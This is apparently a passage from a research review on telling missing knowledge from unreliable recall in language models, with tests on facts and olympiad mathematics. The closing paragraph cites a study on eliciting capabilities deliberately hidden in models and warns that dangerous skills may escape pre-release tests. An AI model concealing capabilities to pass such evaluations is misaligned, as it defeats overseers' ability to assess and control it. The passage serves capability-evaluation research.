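A model might also improve at reasoning by getting better at noticing errors. Bangera and Gupta tested for this in 13 checkpoints from OLMo-2-1B's reinforcement learning. They planted arithmetic mistakes in correct solutions, for example by adding 3 to a number, and trained probes to detect the mistakes from the model's activations at a later step. Given one flawed solution and one sound one, a probe at the main test position identified the flawed one about 80% to 84% of the time, and this accuracy hardly changed between checkpoints.

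Other probes distinguished early checkpoints from late ones well at the final answer (93% by the same measure) but little better than chance at the reasoning steps. Bangera and Gupta conclude that training changed the model's output but not its internal representation of mistakes.

There may have been little left to improve. With more examples, probes at the best layer reached 98%, so the model's activations already contained nearly all the information needed to spot these mistakes. The model's accuracy also rose only slightly between the first and last checkpoints, so a large internal change would have been surprising. And a probe shows only that the information is present, so its score would stay the same if the model learned to act on information it already had.

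### How many weights change

Reinforcement learning also changes relatively few of a model's weights. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared the weights of published models before and after training. Reinforcement learning had left between 68.5% and 96% of them effectively unchanged, including 86% in DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Training on demonstrations had left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

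"Unchanged" here means a weight moved by no more than 0.00001. The models store their weights in a limited-precision format, in which neighbouring values around 0.01 are about 0.00006 apart, so smaller changes can disappear in rounding. Still, the same test showed far more change after demonstration training.

The changed weights were spread across nearly all parts of the network. In one 7-billion-parameter model, 23% had changed, or about 1.6 billion weights, which is ample room for new knowledge. Mukherjee and colleagues think the updates are sparse mainly because the model trains on text close to what it would write anyway. They also found sparse updates when a model trained on a selection of its own solutions without reinforcement learning. The share of changed weights may therefore be better evidence about the training text than about whether the model learned something new.

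### Is choosing the right step an ability?

A base model's ability to write each token, or carry out each kind of step, doesn't show that it can reason. People who argue that the ability was already there usually infer it from these parts. Taken literally, that inference would also mean that a base model can already produce a proof that nobody has found yet, because it can write every token of one. A student who can apply every technique of integration but can't tell which one an integral needs would fail the exam, and we wouldn't say that the student had merely forgotten to use an ability.

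In both kinds of hybrid, the trained model directed the reasoning, and results were much worse without it. Forcing "Wait" by a fixed rule lowered the base model's accuracy, and choosing steps at random gave lower accuracy than choosing the right ones. These experiments are good evidence that the base model can carry out many of the steps, but they can't show that it can direct them, because the trained model did that.

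The base model's uncertainty already indicates many of the important positions, which complicates the idea that training teaches a model "when" to reason. Zhang and colleagues looked for the positions where the base and trained models' predictions differed most. The base model's uncertainty alone was enough to distinguish one of these positions from one other about 95% of the time. But resampling at such positions didn't help, so the harder problem was choosing what to write there.

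The best argument that the base model nearly had the judgement already is that very little training can bring it out. Akgül and colleagues sampled a few hundred replies from a base model to a few dozen problems. Where the model was highly uncertain, they trained it to favour the tokens in correct replies over those in wrong ones, and they kept its other predictions close to the original. They report that this matched or beat full reinforcement learning across three model families, at about a thousandth of the cost. The model still learned from graded attempts, but these were probably too few to teach it to choose well from scratch.

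The method used only problems that the base model sometimes solved, so the base model must sometimes have made all the necessary choices on them itself. On other problems, knowing the individual steps may not be enough. Yuan, Chen and colleagues' model, for example, knew the individual string functions but usually failed to combine them.

Nobody has yet fully separated the effect of timing from that of content. Zhang and colleagues suggest taking only reflective words such as "Wait" from the trained model, at the points it selects, and comparing this with a rule that inserts them equally often. If only the first method helped, the difference would have to come from timing, since the words would be the same.

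## How to tell missing knowledge from unreliable recall

A wrong answer to a mathematics problem doesn't show whether the model lacked the necessary knowledge or failed to use it. Researchers have distinguished these cases most clearly with factual questions, which are simpler because the model only has to produce a name or a date. Their tests can be adapted to mathematics.

### Facts a model has stored but can't recall

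*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. One of its examples is that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

The researchers call a fact encoded if the model can reproduce it in a context like the one where the fact probably appeared in pretraining. In one task, the model has to continue a Wikipedia text that is cut off just before the answer. In the other, a direct question replaces the last sentence of that text. The model replies eight times to each task, and the fact counts as encoded if more than half of the gradable replies to either task are correct. The researchers turn off thinking, the reasoning that many models write before answering, to make it harder for the model to work out the fact from other facts.

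To count as knowing the fact, the model has to pass all of four questions without the article. Two of them ask where Oasis first played, in different words. The other two are reverse questions, which ask which band first played at the Boardwalk. Calderon and colleagues then sort the facts into five profiles:

| Profile | Encoded | Known without thinking | Known with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Not needed |
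| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | No |
| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes |
| Encoding failure | No | No | No |

The strongest models in the test, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26% to 34% of the facts without thinking, and 11% to 12% with thinking. In Google's Gemma 3 family, encoding failures fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, and recall failures made up a growing share of the errors.

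Rare facts were mostly encoded too. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited fifth of the pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited fifth. Without thinking, it recalled 63.3% of the encoded facts from the least-visited pages and 84.6% of those from the most-visited pages.

The definitions exaggerate these gaps, because a model counts as encoding a fact if it passes either of two tasks, but as knowing it only if it answers all four questions correctly. If a model had a 90% chance of passing each of the six, independently, it would encode 99% of the facts but know only 66%, even though recall was no harder than reproducing the text. Real results on the six tasks aren't independent, so this calculation doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the definitions. Nor does it undermine the finding that the facts are stored. The researchers excluded answers that were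 easy to guess, so a model that usually gives the right one after reading the start of the article has probably learned it.

Thinking also helped much more with encoded facts. In models trained to think, it recovered 40% to 65% of the encoded facts that they couldn't recall directly, but only 5% to 20% of the facts they hadn't encoded. If thinking mainly helped models guess or deduce answers, the difference would probably be smaller.

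### Answers a model can recognise but rarely writes

Most of the 13 models did worse on reverse questions when they had to write the answer, a weakness called the reversal curse. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when the questions were direct and 74% when they were reversed. But when the models only had to choose from four options, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones, so the models could recognise answers that they couldn't produce. This is evidence against the explanation earlier researchers often gave, that models fail to learn the link in both directions.

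Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measured this gap in three instruction-trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions, then paired every correct answer with every wrong one. Their measure of knowledge is

K = (pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score) / (all pairs)

The score can be the probability that the model writes the answer, the model's confidence when researchers ask whether the answer is true, or the output of a probe of the model's internal activity.

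One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine with the same number, and Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76.1% and "Volvo" 1.2%. Pairing each of the two acceptable answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. The model's probabilities of writing each answer ranked the correct answer higher in three pairs, its judgements of whether each answer was true did so in five, and the probe did so in all eight.

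For 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 sampled answers was correct. The researchers then added the correct answer to the list. In 9% of all questions, the probe scored it above every wrong answer, although the model had not written it in any of the samples. The figure was 7.2% when they counted only questions where the model also gave the correct answer a probability below 1%.

Some of these cases could be luck. A probe that ranked answers at random would put the added correct answer first one time in ten with nine wrong candidates, and one time in 100 with 99. The researchers also trained the probe on other questions with known answers, so the model may not be able to use the information the probe finds. But even without a probe, asking the models whether an answer was true consistently ranked answers better than using the probability of writing them. This supports a real gap between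 recognizing and generating correct answers, and shows that a correct answer can be missing from 1,000 samples even when the model has some knowledge of it.

Changing how the model answers can help it recall such facts. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) compared the same models with thinking on and off, using up to 100 samples per question. Thinking raised pass@k at every k, and nearly doubled it in some cases, even though most questions needed no chain of reasoning. They then replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Its single-answer accuracy rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% with this filler on one set of questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. The filler never gave the full benefit of thinking. Much of the rest came from related facts the model stated while reasoning, since giving it a short list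 of those facts recovered most of the gain even with thinking off.

Models don't always use this kind of reasoning well. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that reasoning models answered factual questions best when explicitly told to think step by step, and that RLVR could improve their access to stored facts. A higher score after reinforcement learning can therefore come from better recall alone.

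### Knowing, choosing and carrying out a technique

A mathematical technique is harder to test than a fact because the model has to know it, choose it and carry it out, and it may manage one of these but fail at another. *CORE* (2025) asked models that had failed an exercise to describe the concept behind it, and most described it correctly. GPT-4o, for instance, could state the rational root theorem but didn't apply it properly.

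A model can also use a technique that it can't name. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B answered geometry problems with its normal accuracy but almost never listed the theorems it needed. On a scale from 0 to 1, the match between its list and the correct one was 0.03 for easy problems. The match rose to 0.61 when the researchers supplied a shortlist that mixed the right theorems with 20 others. Much of the model's difficulty was probably with the theorems' labels, because training on formal solutions also taught it to name theorems without a shortlist.

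*MathAdv* (Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues, 2026) tested university mathematics in three ways. GPT-5.4 picked the most useful theorem or strategy from a list 83% of the time and gave the right final answer 64% of the time. It wrote a valid proof in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check, only 11% of the time. The three tests used different selections of problems, so comparing the scores doesn't show exactly where the model went wrong. But the gap between 64% and 11% is large enough to show that failing to write a formal proof is weak evidence of missing mathematics.

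A familiar theorem can also be hard to recognise in an unfamiliar form. In *TREAT*, Mazdarani and Toxtli (2026) rewrote the conditions of theorems that all six tested models had identified as familiar. For example, "a is at most b" can become "b equals a plus a non-negative number". The best model, GPT-5.4 Pro, named the theorem in 60.7% of cases. Familiarity was self-reported, so some failures may still come from missing knowledge.

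Xing, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Primitive*, separated finding an idea from using it. They took 182 hard problems from Humanity's Last Exam and had experts check a short description of the key idea behind each one. They tested 12 post-trained models in four ways, and the table shows results for five of the models.

| Model | Names the idea | Solves the problem | Finds the idea in a correct solution | Solves the problem when given the idea |
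|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 82.4% | 67.0% | 100% | 86.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 59.3% | 50.5% | 97.8% | 72.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 24.7% | 52.7% | 92.3% | 78.6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 6.6% | 26.4% | 70.9% | 56.0% |
| R1-Distill-32B | 6.0% | 18.1% | 65.4% | 43.4% |

Giving the models the idea raised the scores of all 12 by 18 to 30 points. On these problems, the models could evidently do the rest once they had the idea. On some problems, GPT-5.4 instead named the right idea but lacked a technical fact or made a mistake in the working.

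Xing and colleagues conclude that finding the idea is the main obstacle. The gains from hints are better evidence for this than another result they cite, that the models had failed to name the idea in 83.6% of the cases where they failed to solve the problem. By the researchers' own scores, the models failed to name the idea about 74% of the time overall, including on problems they solved. Qwen3.6-27B solved twice as many problems as it could name ideas for, often because it found the idea only after it had started working.

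A model may know the right method and all the facts and still make mistakes in carrying out the method. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word at a time and asked for a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but without written reasoning even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 steps. Errors in earlier totals made new errors more likely. Models that reasoned before answering stayed accurate for many more steps, so the failures didn't come from not knowing how to add.

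### One olympiad problem, tested six ways

Suppose a model fails this invented problem:

Find the smallest positive whole number n for which 91³ divides 10ⁿ − 3ⁿ.

The quickest solution uses the lifting-the-exponent lemma. If an odd prime p divides a − b but divides neither a nor b, then the number of factors of p in aⁿ − bⁿ is the number in a − b plus the number in n.

Since 91 = 7 × 13, we need three factors of 7 and three of 13. The difference 10 − 3 has one factor of 7, so n must supply the other two, which makes it a multiple of 49. The lemma doesn't apply directly to 13, because 13 doesn't divide 10 − 3. But 13 does divide 10 + 3, so 10ⁿ − 3ⁿ is a multiple of 13 only when n is even. Writing n = 2m turns the expression into 100ᵐ − 9ᵐ. The difference 100 − 9 = 91 has one factor of 13, so m must be a multiple of 169. The answer is 2 × 49 × 169 = 16,562.

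A researcher can ask the model to state the lemma on its own and separately ask, without naming the lemma, for a rule that counts the factors of p in aⁿ − bⁿ. As with facts, it helps to try several phrasings and to have the model continue a textbook passage that leads up to the lemma. The lemma's conditions matter as much as its formula. A model that ignores them would require n to contain all three factors of 13 and would answer 49 × 2,197 = 107,653.

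An easy question can test whether a model can apply the lifting-the-exponent lemma. For example, how many factors of 3 are there in 7⁹⁰⁰ − 4⁹⁰⁰? The lemma gives three, one from 7 − 4 and two from 900, and the numbers are too large for the model to work out in full. A second question can test whether the model checks that the prime divides the difference of the bases, as the lemma requires. Because 13 does not divide 10 − 3, there are no factors of 13 in 10¹⁶⁹ − 3¹⁶⁹, but a model that applies the formula blindly will answer two.

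One test is to give the model the lemma as a hint, either by name or in full. The name alone contains no mathematics, so success with it suggests that the model knew the lemma but failed to recall it. The full statement can help even a model that never learned the lemma. A hint can also fail for reasons other than missing knowledge. *Towards Solving More Challenging IMO Problems via Decoupled Reasoning and Proving* (2025) found that theorem-proving models often ignored facts that the researchers had already proved for them and started from scratch. In this problem, the model also needs to notice that n must be even, which isn't part of the lemma.

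One test is to **sample many times and check the reasoning**. A few sound solutions among several hundred replies would show that the model can solve the problem, although rarely. *Challenging the Boundaries of Reasoning* (2025) recommends requiring formal proofs to rule out lucky guesses, but GPT-5.4's scores show that many models that understand the mathematics would fail this requirement. For this problem, it may be enough to check that a solution explains why n is even and where 49 and 169 come from.

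**Try a cue.** A gain from an opening such as "Okay" would suggest that the model had the necessary knowledge but usually started badly.

Another test is to train the model briefly on unrelated problems. A short run on geometry and probability can't teach a lemma about divisibility, but it may teach the model to reason at length or present its answer properly. It may also bring back knowledge. *BLUR* (2025), a paper on unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a model, found that further training restored some of the apparently removed information even when the text had little to do with it, though related text restored more. Excess description length is one way to measure how much the training itself supplied.

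Xing and colleagues ran a similar test with related problems, training three Qwen3.5 models on 709 problems from doctoral exams, each with a proof. Among the problems where a model had neither named the idea nor found the answer, training fixed about 21% of those it could solve when given the idea and 7% to 8% of the rest. This suggests that a successful hint helps predict which problems brief training can fix. But a model can also get a problem right just by answering again, and that is more likely on problems it had nearly solved. One of the trained models became 6 points less accurate overall, even though training fixed some of its wrong answers.

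The next table brings the six tests together.

| Outcome | What it suggests | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| The model states the lemma but fails the easy case | It remembers the wording but can't apply it | An arithmetic slip or unfamiliar notation |
| It can't state the lemma but solves the easy case | It knows the method without the name | A different method or a guess |
| It solves the problem when given only the lemma's name | It knew the lemma but didn't choose it | A lucky second attempt |
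| It solves the problem only when given the full statement | It lacked the lemma | It knew the lemma, but the name didn't bring it to mind |
| It fails even with the full statement | It can't carry out the solution | It ignored the hint, missed that n is even or ran out of space |
| A few of several hundred replies contain sound solutions | It can solve the problem but seldom does | It memorised a published solution |
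| A cue helps | It usually starts its replies badly | The cue only fixed the format of the answer |
| Brief unrelated training helps | It already had the knowledge | The training set contained related problems |
| Every test fails | It may lack the lemma | The tests were too weak |

Most of these results mean little when they come from a single problem, so a researcher needs to test many versions. This problem is easy to vary. Changing 10, 3 and 91 to 12, 5 and 119 keeps the method the same and makes the answer 28,322.

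### Controls

Some of the problems should be newer than the model's training data, or freshly generated, so that the model can't have memorised them. Rewording problems is another check. Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues had experts rewrite 30 problems without changing the mathematics. The prover Goedel-Prover-V2 solved six problems only in their original form, and none only in their rewritten form.

Researchers should also run the same tests on a model known to lack the skill, to measure how much a model can learn from the hint alone. An early pretraining checkpoint is one option, although it lacks many other skills too. Another is to invent an operation with its own rules, which no model can have learned. If the full statement of the lemma raises both models' scores from 10% to 60%, the gain is no evidence that either model knew the lemma beforehand.

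A researcher can test how easy the answer is to guess by asking the model for it without any working, as Yue and colleagues did with AIME problems. Here, a model might guess small multiples of 91² because 91² appears in many similar answers.

The effect of a hint should be compared with that of a retry without the hint, because a model that solves a problem 20% of the time will appear to benefit from one useless hint in five. In Mazdarani and Toxtli's test, telling Qwen3 Coder 480B which area of mathematics a theorem came from raised its score from 46.9% to 77.5%. Letting it try again after a failure without the hint raised the score to 74.9%, so the hint added less than 3 points. A quarter of the model's first replies had been in the wrong format, which helps explain why retrying raised the score so much.

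They also gave the models false statements that resembled real theorems. With the same kind of hint, Gemma 3 27B named more of the real theorems but also matched 329 of the 960 false statements to a theorem. Some of its apparent recall therefore probably came from a greater tendency to answer.

An irrelevant hint can also lower a score. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025) gave models theorems that were common in similar problems but didn't always fit. Weaker models tended to become less accurate, and in one case o3-mini abandoned a promising approach to use the supplied theorem. Xing and colleagues instead gave each model its own guesses at the key idea. This barely changed the scores of GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.4 nano and lowered Qwen3.6-27B's from 52.7% to 41.2%, so stating an idea first can't explain why correct ideas helped.

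The correct ideas may have revealed too much, since the annotators had seen the solutions. When GPT-5.4 wrote the ideas from the problems alone, the three models gained 12 to 16 points, compared with 21 to 26 from the checked versions. A step-by-step plan from GPT-5.4 added 3 to 10 points. The smaller gains still support the main finding, and they are a better estimate of how much an idea helps when it doesn't reveal the answer.

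### Why a low score can't settle the question

Suppose two models each solve 40% of a set of problems like the one above. When they are given the lemma's name, one solves 80% and the other still solves 40%. The first probably knew the lemma but often failed to use it, while the second may not know it or may be failing at a later step. Accuracy without the hint couldn't distinguish the two models because it was the same for both.

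The pattern of wrong answers gives some evidence of whether knowledge is missing or just recalled unreliably. *Know More, Know Clearer* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) samples several answers to each question and uses the model's accuracy and uncertainty to classify its knowledge as mastered, confused or missing. Unstable answers that are occasionally right suggest confusion, while high uncertainty and consistent failure suggest that the knowledge is missing. But Gemma's answer to the Volvo question shows that a model can be confidently wrong while its internal activity still favours the right answer.

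A well-controlled test can show that a model has an ability, but failing the test can't prove that the ability is absent, because there is always another prompt, sampling method or training run to try. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, trained small image generators on coloured shapes. At one stage of training, prompts couldn't make the models produce a new combination of colour and size, but changing their internal activity could. Similarly, *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy after several methods had apparently removed knowledge learned in pretraining. Repeated failures still make absence more likely, especially if other models that have the skill pass the same tests.

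Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, tested methods for eliciting skills that had been deliberately hidden in models. In a coding task, only fine-tuning could bring out the best-hidden skill. A model that fails every test for a dangerous capability before release may therefore still show it once someone finds a better prompt or trains the model further.
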